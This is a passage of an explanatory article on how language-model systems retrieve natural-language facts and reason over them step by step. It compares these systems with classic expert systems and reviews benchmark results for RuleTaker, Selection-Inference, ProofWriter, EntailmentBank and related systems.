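# Natural-language knowledge bases as neuro-symbolic reasoning: how language models retrieve facts and reason over them step by step

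## Background: knowledge bases, proof search and language models

A natural-language knowledge base is a store of ordinary sentences that a computer program can use as premises when it answers a question. The sentences may come from a school science book ("metals conduct electricity"), a legal code or an encyclopedia. The program selects a few relevant sentences and passes them to a language model, a neural network trained to process and produce text. The model draws a conclusion, which the program adds to its premises. The program repeats this retrieve-and-reason loop until it finds an answer or the search ends without one.

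Yang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Reasoning over Natural Language as Knowledge Representation*, surveyed systems of this kind and argued that they could count as a new type of neuro-symbolic method. A neuro-symbolic system combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules for handling them. The surveyed systems use sentences instead of formal symbols, and their components are neural, but Yang and colleagues argued that their goal and design, logical reasoning over a knowledge base, are typical of symbolic systems. Judging that argument takes some familiarity with the older programs that the design resembles.

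### Expert systems

Those older programs are expert systems, which hold the knowledge of specialists in a narrow field and apply it to particular cases. The knowledge base contains facts about particular things or kinds, and rules, by which a conclusion follows if certain conditions hold. The inference engine is a separate program that searches the facts and rules for a proof. According to a 1982 overview from NIST, the US standards agency, researchers turned to this design, which relied more on knowledge than on search, because earlier techniques worked on games and toy problems, but on real problems the number of possibilities to search tended to grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

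The best-known example is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. One of its rules concluded, with a certainty of 0.9, that an organism was bacteroides if it came from a blood culture, was rod-shaped and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), grew without oxygen and had probably entered through the gut.

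*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the MYCIN experiments, traces the practice of keeping such rules separate from the program that uses them to DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford system for chemistry. The first version of DENDRAL stored the atomic weight of carbon in a function that returned 12 when given the letter C. Whenever a test case involved an element or isotope that the function did not cover, a programmer had to rewrite it. The team then moved the weights into a table that the code looked up, which made adding an element trivial.

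### A proof in formal notation

A small example serves for everything that follows. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, built a set of about 6,000 science questions around an "open book" of 1,326 elementary facts. To answer the question in their title, a student combines a fact from the book, that metals conduct electricity, with something that everybody knows, that a suit of armor is made of metal. In the notation of an expert system, the knowledge base could look like this:

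```
MadeOf(armor, metal)
Conducts(X, electricity) ⇐ MadeOf(X, metal)
```

The first line is a fact. The second is a rule in which the arrow means "if", so X conducts electricity if X is made of metal. MadeOf and Conducts are predicates, which name properties and relations. Armor, metal and electricity are constants, which name particular things or kinds, and X is a variable, which can stand for any constant.

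Both lines are Horn clauses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* entry defines a literal as a simple formula such as MadeOf(armor, metal), or the negation of one, and a clause as a set of literals joined by "or". A Horn clause has at most one literal that is not negated. According to the Swiss university EPFL's online definition, it is named after the logician Alfred Horn, who pointed out the importance of such formulas in 1951. The armor rule is a Horn clause because "if X is made of metal, X conducts" is the same as "X is not made of metal, or X conducts". A rule with several conditions has several negated literals but still only one positive literal. This restriction makes proof search simple because a Horn rule never concludes "A or B". To prove A, the engine only has to find a rule that concludes A and then prove each of its conditions.

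To apply a rule, the engine has to match formulas, which it does by unification. Two formulas unify if some way of filling in their variables makes them identical, which requires the same predicate and the same number of arguments. Conducts(armor, electricity) unifies with Conducts(X, electricity) by setting X to armor, but not with Conducts(rubber, electricity), because armor and rubber are different constants in the same position.

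Suppose now that the question is whether the armor conducts electricity. Backward chaining starts from the goal and works towards the facts:

1. The goal is Conducts(armor, electricity). No stored fact matches it.
2. The conclusion of the rule unifies with the goal when X is armor. The engine replaces the goal with the condition of the rule, which now reads MadeOf(armor, metal).
3. The new goal is identical to a stored fact. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

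Real knowledge bases offer many candidate rules at each step, and most don't lead to a proof. The University of Pavia's 2025–2026 course slides, *SLD Resolution in First Order Logic*, give the standard procedure. If a candidate fails to unify, the engine tries the next one. If the candidates run out, it turns to another open goal, and if it has explored every goal without success, it reports failure. The search is usually depth-first, following one line of proof to its end before trying another. Prolog, the main logic programming language, works this way.

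Forward chaining runs in the opposite direction. The engine starts with MadeOf(armor, metal), which satisfies the rule's condition, and adds Conducts(armor, electricity) to the knowledge base, where it can serve as a premise for further rules. It stops when it derives the goal or when no rule yields anything new. Both methods reach the same conclusion here, but the amount of work can differ. With a thousand metal objects in the knowledge base, forward chaining may derive a thousand conclusions when only one is needed. Backward chaining tries only rules that could prove the goal, though some of these attempts fail.

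The step from English to notation hides a decision. "Metals conduct electricity" is on its face a statement about a material, so a literal translation would be Conducts(metal, electricity). With that fact in place of the armor rule the proof fails, because nothing in the knowledge base says that an object conducts if its material does. It needs one more rule:

```
Conducts(X, electricity) ⇐ MadeOf(X, Y) ∧ Conducts(Y, electricity)
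```

The sign ∧ means "and". Either translation is defensible, but whoever builds the knowledge base must choose one and use it consistently. A human reader infers from material to object without noticing.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

The armor proof is a deduction. Yang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reasoning by what the premises do for the conclusion:

- In deduction, true premises make it impossible for the conclusion to be false.
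- In induction, the conclusion generalizes beyond the premises, as when someone tests copper, iron and silver and infers that all metals conduct.
- In abduction, the conclusion adds a specific claim that would explain the premises, as when someone finds that a suit of armor conducts and infers that it is probably metal.

The systems in the sections that follow aim mainly at deduction.

Deduction in this strict sense is monotonic, meaning that adding premises can add conclusions but never removes one. Everyday reasoning is not, as John McCarthy explained in *Common Sense Reasoning*, part of a 1984 lecture. Someone who learns that you own a car may conclude that it makes sense to ask you for a ride, then drop that conclusion on hearing that the car is at the repair shop. The same lecture mentions the closed-world assumption, under which a program treats whatever it cannot prove as false. This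 is convenient for a complete timetable but risky for an incomplete one, because the program cannot distinguish a false statement from a missing entry.

### Where exact matching fails

A proof can also fail when the knowledge is present in different words. Weir, Clark and Van Durme (2022), in *NELLIE*, a paper on a system that adapts the expert-system design to sentences, illustrate the older method with a small disease classifier. Let the knowledge base hold one fact, and let a user ask about the flu:

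```
Fact:   Contagious(influenza)
Query:  Contagious(flu)
```

The predicates agree, but flu and influenza are different constants, so unification fails. To the engine the two words have no more in common than flu and armor. Somebody has to write down that they name the same disease, and also what follows from sharing a name:

```
OtherName(flu, influenza)
Contagious(X) ⇐ OtherName(X, Y) ∧ Contagious(Y)
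```

Now the query unifies with the rule's conclusion when X is flu. The first condition becomes OtherName(flu, Y), which matches the stored fact when Y is influenza. The second condition then becomes Contagious(influenza), which is in the knowledge base.

The repair transfers only contagiousness from one name to the other, so a question about the symptoms of flu would need another rule of the same form, or a general treatment of equality built into the engine. It also works in only one direction, so if some other fact mentions "flu" and a question says "influenza", the engine needs OtherName(influenza, flu) as well. And it does not help a user who types "the grippe". MYCIN was similarly rigid in use. By McCarthy's account, when a physician entered a bacterium that the program did not list, it replied "unrecognized response".

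### Two classic complaints

Two criticisms of expert systems recur throughout the later literature. One is the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, meaning that people have to write the knowledge in formal notation, which is slow. The other is brittleness, the tendency to fail just outside the range of cases their builders had in mind. Yang and colleagues and Weir and colleagues both cite a 1988 work by Musen and Van der Lei on these weaknesses.

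The bottleneck contrasts sharply with the original ambition. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed the Advice Taker, a program whose behavior would be "improvable merely by making statements to it". The statements would be in a formal language, but the person making them would need little or no knowledge of how the program worked or what it already contained. The program would automatically draw a wide class of immediate consequences from whatever it was told.

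MYCIN let a person type a rule in stilted English, which the program translated into its internal code and then back into English for approval. Revising the rules was slower. *Knowledge Engineering* describes a cycle in which a medical expert told a knowledge engineer (a specialist in encoding other people's expertise) which rules to add or change, and the engineer edited the knowledge base and reran old cases. If an old case now came out wrong, the two started again. If none did, the expert tried new cases until new problems appeared. Buchanan and Shortliffe's team had also assumed that experts could write each rule without looking at the others and without knowing how the program would use it. But some experts had to see similar rules before they could decide how much certainty to attach to a new one, and some had to understand how it would affect the whole solution.

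McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, defined brittle systems as ones that are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not recognize their own limits. The medical expert system MYCIN, used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. Yet for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before the treatment ended. MYCIN had no representation of illness or death, so the physician had to supply the missing common sense.

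Yang and colleagues define brittleness more narrowly, as failure whenever the knowledge base lacks some of the knowledge a problem requires. The difference matters for any proposed fix, because a program can get better at answering questions that go beyond its knowledge base without getting better at flagging that they do. In the cholera case, flagging was the ability that mattered.

The cause of these problems is also disputed. The abstract of *Knowledge Engineering for Clinical Consultation Programs*, a paper from the end of the 1980s, attributes both the bottleneck and brittleness to the difficulty of building a computational model of a field such as medicine. Programs that learned to recognize patterns in data, the main rivals of expert systems at the time, faced similar problems. If that is right, replacing formulas with sentences, which Yang and colleagues expect to ease both problems,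 will help only as far as it makes the modeling easier.

### Language models, embeddings and retrieval

The sentence-based systems keep the division between a store of knowledge and a reasoning program, but replace the formal machinery with neural networks. A language model takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. To write a sentence, the computer picks a likely next word or fragment, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of one task, or prompt it by putting instructions and examples in its input.

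During training, a language model stores a good deal of knowledge about the world in its weights, so it can complete "a suit of armor is made of" without a knowledge base. A sentence-based system can therefore take a premise from either the knowledge base or the model's weights, whereas the engine of an expert system can use only the knowledge base. A conclusion is grounded if it rests only on statements found in the knowledge base.

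An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a neural network computes for a piece of text. The network's training places texts with similar meanings close together, so that "the flu is contagious" and "influenza spreads from person to person" receive similar lists although they share hardly any words. A common measure of closeness for two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

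cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two lists, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the arrows in space that the lists represent. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows.

A retriever is a program that takes a query and returns the entries of a knowledge base that fit it best. Older retrievers count shared words and give rare words more weight. Embedding-based retrievers convert every stored sentence into a list of numbers in advance, then do the same for the query and return the sentences whose numbers are closest to it. Weir and colleagues' retriever searches about 9,000 science sentences and returns 15 at a time. They trained it to place each statement as close as possible to the facts that support it, rather than to sentences with similar meaning. For example, "a suit of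 armor is made of metal" supports the claim that armor conducts electricity but doesn't mean the same thing.

Retrieval alone does not prove an answer. A search for the armor question might well return a sentence about how knights polished their armor, which has no bearing on conductivity. A system can also have the right sentences and still answer wrongly. When Mihaylov and colleagues gave a 2018 neural network both facts needed for each question, it answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with about 92% for people. Current models are far stronger, but finding premises and combining them remain separate operations, and a system can fail at either.

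An entailment model, a neural network that predicts whether one or more sentences imply another, often checks the combining step. It takes the premises and a hypothesis as input and returns a confidence score for whether the hypothesis follows. Because it must process each combination of premises and hypothesis together, it is much slower than comparing precomputed embeddings, so systems usually run the retriever over the whole store and the entailment model only over the sentences retrieved. Given the premise "influenza is contagious" and the hypothesis "the flu is contagious", a good entailment model returns a high score without anyone having to record that the two names are equivalent.

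Entailment between sentences is looser than logical consequence, because the people who label training examples tend to accept any conclusion that a sensible reader would draw using some background knowledge. How much background knowledge to allow is a matter of convention. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) scores several attempts to prove that a suit of armor conducts electricity. One pair of premises got top marks for factual accuracy and relevance but only 3 out of 5 for completeness, because it left out that armor is made of metal. Most readers would have supplied that premise themselves, but the Horn-clause engine would have stopped without it.

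## The loop: choosing facts, drawing a conclusion and repeating

### Applying English rules in a single pass

The retrieve-and-reason loop works only if a language model can apply rules written in English. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) tested that ability without retrieval or a loop. They generated small random sets of facts and rules in formal notation, had a conventional inference program derive everything that followed, and used templates to turn the formulas into English. One example includes the fact "Bob is big" and the rules "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green", from which it follows in two steps that Bob is green. The names and properties are random, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. Any statement that can't be derived counts as false (the closed-world assumption).

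The team fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on data sets of 100,000 such questions and called the resulting models RuleTakers. A RuleTaker receives all the facts and rules together with one statement, and returns "true" or "false". It answered about 99% of questions correctly on sets of facts and rules that were not in its training data, where guessing would get 50%. A model trained on questions of up to three steps could also handle longer chains, getting 98.8% of four-step questions and 97.6% of five-step questions right. But a model trained on questions of up to two steps got only 71.1% right at three steps and 37.2% at five.

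Clark and colleagues left open whether such a model reasons or merely reproduces the answers of a reasoner, and their further tests gave mixed evidence. In one test they deleted a single sentence from the input. When the proof needed that sentence, the model correctly changed its answer from "true" to "false" in 81% of cases. In the other 19% it still answered "true" although no proof remained, an error a theorem prover would never make. Rewording the input caused more errors. Crowdworkers rewrote the template sentences, for example changing "is blue" to "often feels rather blue", and the best of the original models answered only about 67% of the questions correctly. A model also trained on reworded sentences reached 98.8%.

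The loop is meant to address two further drawbacks of using a RuleTaker with a large knowledge base. Every sentence has to fit into the model's input at once, and the one-word output doesn't show how the model reached it.

### The parts of the loop

Most of the systems that followed are variations on one program:

```
state ← sentences supplied with the question, or retrieved for it
repeat
    selected   ← SELECT(state, question)
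    conclusion ← INFER(selected)
    if VERIFY(selected, conclusion) rejects the step, return to SELECT
    state      ← state + conclusion
until STOP(state, question)
return the answer
```

The state is everything the program may use as a premise at a given moment. Selection picks a few sentences from it, and inference turns them into one new sentence. The verifier, which many systems omit, accepts or rejects the step before the conclusion enters the state. The stopping rule ends the loop when the question is settled or the program has used up its allotted rounds. These steps can use separate language models or one model with different prompts.

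To run the armor example forward, let the knowledge base hold its facts in slightly finer pieces than before, along with a sentence that has no bearing on the question:

```
1. A suit of armor is made of steel.
2. Steel is a metal.
3. Metals conduct electricity.
4. Knights polished their armor.
```

The question is again whether a suit of armor conducts electricity. The state develops as follows:

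```
Start           1, 2, 3, 4
After round 1   1, 2, 3, 4
                5. A suit of armor is made of metal.        (from 1 and 2)
After round 2   1, 2, 3, 4, 5
                6. A suit of armor conducts electricity.    (from 3 and 5)
```

Sentence 6 answers the question, so the loop stops. Sentence 5 was not in the original knowledge base, and the second round could use it only because the first round had stored it. The second round also goes from "metals conduct" to "things made of metal conduct". The formal version had to state this step explicitly, whereas the inference model made it without a stored rule. This saves work, but the missing premise came from the model's weights, so sentence 6 is not strictly grounded.

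In the first round, a model might instead have inferred from sentences 1 and 4 that knights polished steel, which is true but useless. This program only adds sentences, so a useless conclusion just takes up room, but any later round could use a false one as a premise.

How to store the state and when to stop are still open design questions. In *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems*, Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) argue that current systems leave both implicit. The state is usually a growing text with no record of which claims conflict or which questions remain open, and the loop usually ends after a fixed number of rounds. They propose storing the state as a graph of claims, partial answers and open questions, with links that show which items support, require or contradict each other. Every item and link has a confidence weight.

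Their stopping rule compares two orders of doing the same work. Let θ be the state and P_e the operation of adding a new piece of evidence e. Let Q be the operation of tidying the state, which merges duplicates and removes or weakens the less credible of two conflicting claims. The order-gap is the distance between the two results:

Ω(θ; e) = ‖Q(P_e(θ)) − P_e(Q(θ))‖

Suppose the state contains conflicting claims that a suit of armor is steel and that it is leather, and the next piece of evidence favors leather. If the program tidies first, it may discard the leather claim before the evidence arrives. If it adds the evidence first, the leather claim may survive. The gap between the two results is then large, and the program should continue. The program stops when the average gap over the last few rounds falls below a threshold. Guha and colleagues point out that a small gap does not guarantee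 a true answer. They illustrate the rule with a two-dimensional calculation, so it is unclear how well it would work on real questions.

### Separating selection from inference

The clearest early version of the loop is Selection-Inference, which Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) developed at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They first tested DeepMind's Gopher language models on 50 tasks that involve logical reasoning. The models did fairly well when a task needed a single inference and poorly when they had to chain several. On the 38 multiple-choice tasks, even the largest model, with 280 billion weights, was on average only 13.6% above chance. The team therefore used a program to chain the steps and the model only to carry out each one.

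Each round consists of two separate calls to the same language model. In the selection call, the prompt contains five worked examples, the current state and the question, and the result is a small set of sentences. In the inference call, the prompt contains five examples of a different kind and the selected sentences, and the model writes one sentence that follows from them. With C_t for the state in round t, q for the question, s_t for the selection and i_t for the inferred sentence, the round is:

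s_t = Select(C_t, q)
i_t = Infer(s_t)
C_{t+1} = C_t ∪ {i_t}

The inference call in the second line receives neither the question q nor the unselected sentences, so it cannot guess the answer and output it as a conclusion. Any answer has to come through the selected sentences.

That arrangement would achieve little if the selection step could invent facts, as the model often did when it wrote its selections freely. In the final version, the program computes the probability the language model assigns to each sentence of the state as a continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable one, so selection can only copy existing sentences. It then appends that sentence to the prompt and scores the candidates again to find the next. The number of sentences per selection and the number of rounds are fixed in advance, and the last inferred sentence is the answer.

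In one of Creswell and colleagues' examples, the question is what color Greg, a lion, is. In the first round, the selection step picks the sentences that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white, and the model infers that lions are white. In the second round, it applies this new rule to Greg. Inferring the rule is an induction from a single case, which a Horn-clause engine would not make. In another example, the first round infers that swans are often gray, which does not help with a question about lions, and the second round infers the useful rule about lions. Creswell and colleagues present this as recovery from an error, but the first conclusion was only irrelevant. The loop has no way to withdraw a false conclusion, and they list verifiers among the improvements still to make.

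They tested the system on ten tasks, five of them from the data set that accompanies ProofWriter, a system described below. Every question came with the sentences needed to answer it, usually mixed with irrelevant ones, so the system did not have to search a knowledge base. The loop used the smaller Gopher model, which has 7 billion weights. For comparison, both models also answered the questions directly and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning and then its answer in a single pass.

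| Method, with five examples in the prompt | 7 billion weights | 280 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.94% | 31.19% |
| Chain of thought | 41.32% | 44.03% |
| Selection-Inference | 58.75% | – |

Creswell and colleagues describe the gain over direct answers both as "over 100%" and as almost a tripling, but the table shows a twentyfold increase. The direct-answer score of 2.94% is a poor measure of what the small model could do unaided, because an answer counted as correct only if its first sentence matched the expected text, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The same model got 57.31% right when choosing from listed options. Some of those correct choices will have been lucky guesses, so the true baseline lies between the two scores. The comparison with chain of thought is fairer because both methods had worked reasoning in their examples. In that comparison, the separate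 calls improved accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

Fine-tuning showed that selection is harder than inference. On the ProofWriter data, the inference model exceeded 99% accuracy after 300 training steps. The selection model trained for 40,000 steps and still made more mistakes, particularly on questions with long proofs, because choosing the first sentences of a long proof requires planning. With both models fine-tuned, the system got 78.95% of these questions right, up from 57.93%.

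### Connected and valid traces

The record of selections and inferences that such a system leaves behind is its reasoning trace. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, stated what a good trace must satisfy, following textbook logic:

- A reasoning step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is a set of statements (the selection) and i is a statement (the inference).
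- A reasoning trace is a pair ⟨C, T⟩, where C is the set of statements given at the start and T is a sequence of steps.
- A trace is connected if every statement in every selection either belongs to C or is the inference of an earlier step.
- A trace is valid if it is connected and, in every step, i follows logically from s.

The armor trace is connected because sentences 1, 2 and 3 were given and sentence 5 was inferred in the first round. If the second round had used "armor is made of copper", which was neither given nor inferred, the trace would not be connected. If it had used sentences 3 and 5 but concluded that knights conduct electricity, the trace would be connected but not valid. The original second step is not valid under the strict definition either, because it relies on the unstated premise that an object conducts electricity if its material does.

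Creswell and Shanahan's system guarantees connection because the selection model writes only labels such as "sent 3", and a program replaces each label with the stored sentence. A language model draws each inference, so the system cannot guarantee validity, but it makes invalid steps less likely, again by not showing the question to the inference model.

The last two fine-tuned models in the system are the halter and the value function. The halter uses the latest inference and the question to predict whether the question can now be answered. If so, it uses that inference to choose among the available options. If the system runs out of rounds first, it returns "Unknown". The value function estimates the probability that the latest step of a trace is correct. It guides a beam search, which extends several candidate traces in parallel and keeps only the best few after each round. In the value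 function's training data, "correct" meant both logically sound and on the shortest path to the answer, so a low score may indicate a bad inference or a valid step off the shortest path.

On the ProofWriter data, the complete system, built on models with 7 billion weights, answered 88.1% of questions correctly. A model of the same size that wrote out a proof and then an answer got 65.4%. Much of the gain came from the search, without which the system scored 78.3%. On science questions with irrelevant sentences mixed in, however, the most accurate system wrote its proofs freely and used the same halter and search. It got 76.2% right, compared with 72.9% for Creswell and Shanahan's system, but it made up facts in 40% of the problems, while theirs did so in almost none.

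### From whole proofs to single steps

In their survey, Yang and colleagues divide methods for generating proofs into three stages. In stage 1 a model writes the whole proof at once, in stage 2 a system builds it step by step, and in stage 3 a verifier checks each step. The stages describe techniques more than periods, because one early paper, *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), already covered the first two. It fine-tuned T5, a language model that turns one text into another, in two ways on RuleTaker-style questions.

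The All-At-Once version writes the answer and the complete proof as one string. The Iterative version does exhaustive forward chaining in English. The model writes a single new conclusion together with the sentences it rests on, and the program adds the conclusion to the input and runs the model again, until the model returns "None" because nothing new follows. The program looks for the question, or its negation, among the conclusions only after the loop ends.

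The two versions performed about equally well when the test questions were no deeper than the training questions. Iterative did better when Tafjord and colleagues trained both on proofs of up to three steps and tested them on longer ones. At four steps, All-At-Once got 69.9% of proofs exactly right and Iterative got 88.9%. At five steps, the figures were 27.4% and 87.8%. All-At-Once has to generate a longer and more complicated string for every additional step, while Iterative repeats the same small task. Iterative's mistakes accumulate, but single steps were so reliable that the effect was small over five steps.

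A drawback of the Iterative version is that it derives everything it can, whatever the question. This was manageable in the tests, where each set of facts and rules had at most 21 conclusions. In a general science collection, almost every pair of related sentences yields a conclusion, and the state would soon exceed T5's default input limit of 512 tokens (words or word fragments). Tafjord and colleagues suggested a guided search, backward chaining or a retrieval mechanism as remedies.

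### EntailmentBank

Results on randomly generated rules about green and rough people are weak evidence of how such systems would handle real knowledge. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, built a harder test called EntailmentBank. Trained annotators wrote an entailment tree for each of 1,840 school science questions and its correct answer. The tree is a proof whose leaves are known facts, whose inner nodes are intermediate conclusions and whose root is the answer, phrased as a statement. A tree takes about 20 minutes to write and has on average 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps. Each step must be an inference that a person would typically make, which is a looser standard than strict logical entailment.

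The system under test receives the statement at the root and must reconstruct the tree. Dalvi and colleagues set three tasks of increasing difficulty:

- In Task 1 the system also receives exactly the sentences that form the leaves.
- In Task 2 it receives the leaves mixed with irrelevant sentences.
- In Task 3 it has to find the leaves itself in a collection of about 12,000 sentences.

Only Task 3 resembles work with a knowledge base. The main score is the share of trees whose leaves, structure and intermediate conclusions are all correct. An intermediate conclusion counts as correct if a language model rates its meaning as close enough. Dalvi and colleagues' system, EntailmentWriter, writes the whole tree at once. It got 35.3% of trees fully correct in Task 1, 25.6% in Task 2 and 2.9% in Task 3.

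The score is too strict. If the annotator combined three sentences in one step and the system combined the same three in two steps, the tree counts as wrong even though both versions are sound. Dalvi and colleagues judged 50 of the Task 1 trees by hand and accepted 58%, compared with about 36% under the automatic score. There is no such estimate for Task 3, and the same correction would probably not apply, because the failures there have a different cause. The whole collection was too long for T5's input, so a retriever first picked out 25 sentences, which on average included only 66.1% of the leaves needed to rebuild the tree. Some trees also depend on details of the particular question, such as "a ball rolls down a hill", which no general collection contains.

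### Retrieving again and checking steps

In *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022) present IRGR, a system that searches the collection before every step, using the statement to be proved and the latest step as its query. A single search at the start is likely to miss facts that share few words with the statement to be proved. For example, one EntailmentBank tree explains why astronauts need the oxygen in their spacesuit backpacks. One of its leaves is "a human is a kind of animal", which has almost no words in common with the statement about astronauts. The later section on finding the next fact covers this problem in larger collections.

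IRGR got 11.5% of Task 3 trees fully correct. The figure fell to 8.2% when Ribeiro and colleagues had IRGR retrieve only once instead of repeatedly, and to 3.2% when they also stopped the first search from using sentences already found to find others. In Tasks 1 and 2, which involve no retrieval, IRGR did about as well as an EntailmentWriter of the same size, so nearly all of its advantage came from finding more of the leaves. But it got no Task 3 tree of three or more steps fully correct.

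A stage 3 system addresses a different weakness. A model that can see the goal while writing proof steps tends to write whatever leads to it. In *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) give an example where the goal is to prove that the next new moon will occur on June 30. The premises are that a new moon is a phase of the moon, and that a phase recurs after 28 days. Working back from the goal, EntailmentWriter concluded that the next new moon will come "28 days after June 2", although no premise mentions June. Hiding the goal from the model, as Selection-Inference does at the inference call, prevents this, but Yang, Deng and Chen observe that such models tend to produce many sound steps that don't help prove the goal.

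Their system, NLProofS, leaves the goal in view and adds a verifier. The verifier is a separate neural network that receives the premises and conclusion of one step and returns a score between 0 and 1 for whether the conclusion follows. The system averages this with the proof-writing model's own probability for the step. The score of a whole proof is that of its weakest part:

score(u) = min(score of the step that yields u, score(v₁), …, score(v_l))

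Here v₁ to v_l are the premises from which the step derives u, and sentences from the knowledge base score 1. If the two steps of the armor proof scored 0.9 and 0.7, the proof would score 0.7. A proof that went from steel armor to conductivity in a single step scoring 0.6 would rank lower, although it is shorter. The system generates a first proof, looks for better steps to replace or extend its parts, and stops when no new step raises a score.

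NLProofS got 33.3% of Task 2 trees fully correct, against 20.9% for an EntailmentWriter of the same size. The verifier accounts for only 1.4 points of this difference, because the full search reached 31.9% without the verifier's scores. That gain is within the variation between training runs. Yang, Deng and Chen's own reimplementation of writing the tree at once scored 27.1%, and writing it step by step without search scored 31.8%. The main bottleneck was proposing correct steps. When the team added the correct next steps to the candidates that the proof-writing model proposed, the share of correct trees rose by 29.2 points. It rose by only 0.8 points when the verifier always gave correct steps the top score.

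The verifier mattered much more on RuleTaker questions, where the full system got 99.3% of answers right and the version without the verifier's scores got only 67.0%. This is because every statement in EntailmentBank is true, so a system that can make a plausible case for anything loses little there. A RuleTaker statement may be false, and the system has to notice that the proof of it is bad. A user's question is more like a RuleTaker statement, because nobody knows the answer in advance.

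*METGEN* (Hong et al., 2022) is another stepwise system without a verifier. It combines small modules, each for one type of reasoning, in a beam search that can extend a tree from its leaves or its root. The following table gives the share of fully correct trees on each of the three tasks. All the systems use the version of T5 with about 740 million weights, except the larger EntailmentWriter, which has 11 billion.

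| System | Source | Task 1: leaves given | Task 2: irrelevant sentences added | Task 3: whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, larger | Dalvi and colleagues | 35.3% | 25.6% | 2.9% |
| EntailmentWriter, smaller | Dalvi and colleagues | 33.5% | 20.9% | 2.4% |
| METGEN | Hong and colleagues | 36.5% | 27.7% | 8.6% |
| IRGR | Ribeiro and colleagues | 32.1% | 21.8% | 11.5% |
| NLProofS | Yang, Deng and Chen | 38.9% | 33.3% | 6.9% |

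Yang and colleagues' survey lists the same Task 3 figures except for IRGR, which it puts at 11.8%. Ribeiro and colleagues note that they revised their results after the conference version, which probably explains the difference. With 340 test questions, 11.5% is about 39 trees.

The ranking of the systems in the last column does not follow the three stages. NLProofS, the only one with a verifier, leads when the leaves are supplied but falls behind IRGR and METGEN on the whole collection. It uses the same 25 retrieved sentences as EntailmentWriter, and its verifier cannot recover a leaf that retrieval missed. The models date from 2021 and 2022 and are far weaker than today's, so the absolute numbers are mainly of historical interest. The dependence on retrieval, however, is a result of the design and affects any system that receives only part of its knowledge base.

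### Whether the trace produces the answer

Whether a readable trace shows how a system reached its answer depends on how the system is built. An EntailmentBank tree cannot be the source of the answer, because the answer is part of the statement the system receives. The tree is written afterwards to explain the answer, though it may be a good explanation. All-At-Once ProofWriter determines whether a statement is true, but it generates text from left to right and writes the answer before the proof, so the answer cannot be based on the written proof.

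Tafjord and colleagues checked such proofs by asking the same model about each step separately. When the model had been trained on proofs of at most three steps, 27.4% of its five-step proofs were correct, but only 13.8% were both correct and confirmed step by step. The other correct proofs contained steps that the model did not confirm when asked about them separately.

The Iterative version has an advantage here because the model actually took every step in its proof. Tafjord and colleagues call such proofs faithful. However, in each round the model receives the entire state and returns a conclusion with the sentences that supposedly support it, and nothing in the design ensures that those sentences determined the conclusion. Selection-Inference avoids this problem by giving the inference call only the selected sentences, so the conclusion can depend only on them and the model's weights.

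Creswell and Shanahan tested how much answers depend on the supplied sentences. On science questions, they replaced the relevant sentences with those from another question, so a system relying on them should fail. Their system answered 9.4% correctly, compared with 23.0% for EntailmentWriter and 30.0% for the model that writes a proof and then an answer. They take this as a sign that the other systems rely on knowledge in their weights or on chance. Chance may explain most of these correct answers, because the questions typically have four options and guessing would get about 25%. Their own system scores below 25% because it can return "Unknown".

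A second test removed the facts from the ProofWriter data but kept the rules, which makes a proof impossible. The accuracy of Creswell and Shanahan's system dropped by 48.8 points, and it correctly returned "Unknown" in 69.7% of cases. The proof-then-answer model lost only 4.3 points and EntailmentWriter 0.1, but they had little accuracy to lose, since even with the facts they scored only about 65% and 53% on true-or-false questions. The tests show that the loop-based system's answers depend on the sentences it receives. For the other two, they mainly show that the models had not learned to use the proofs they wrote.

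Even in the loop-based systems, the trace does not record why the selection model chose one sentence over another. Creswell and colleagues imagine a question about a lion's color in a context with one white lion and one green lion. The trace would show which lion the system had relied on, so a reader could object, but it would not show why the system chose that lion. The selection model also receives the question as input, so it could in principle arrive at an answer from its weights and then pick the sentences that support it. The argument would then be one-sided, even though every step was sound and every premise came from the store.

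An inference step can also add information without showing it in the trace. Ribeiro and colleagues found a step in which IRGR combined the facts that kilograms measure heavy objects and that a car is usually a heavy object, and concluded that kilograms measure the mass of a car. The premises do not mention mass, and the trace does not show that the model added it. A Horn-clause engine would have stopped at this step. It also tries candidate rules in a fixed order, so anyone can check its choice of rule by retracing by hand which formulas unified.

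## Proving a statement backwards from a collection of sentences

Backward chaining avoids much of a forward loop's guesswork, because the goal determines which premises are worth looking for. But a program can't find those premises among ordinary sentences by unification. Two sentences rarely match word for word, and few textbook sentences are rules whose conclusion is exactly the goal.

### Backward chaining with supplied rules

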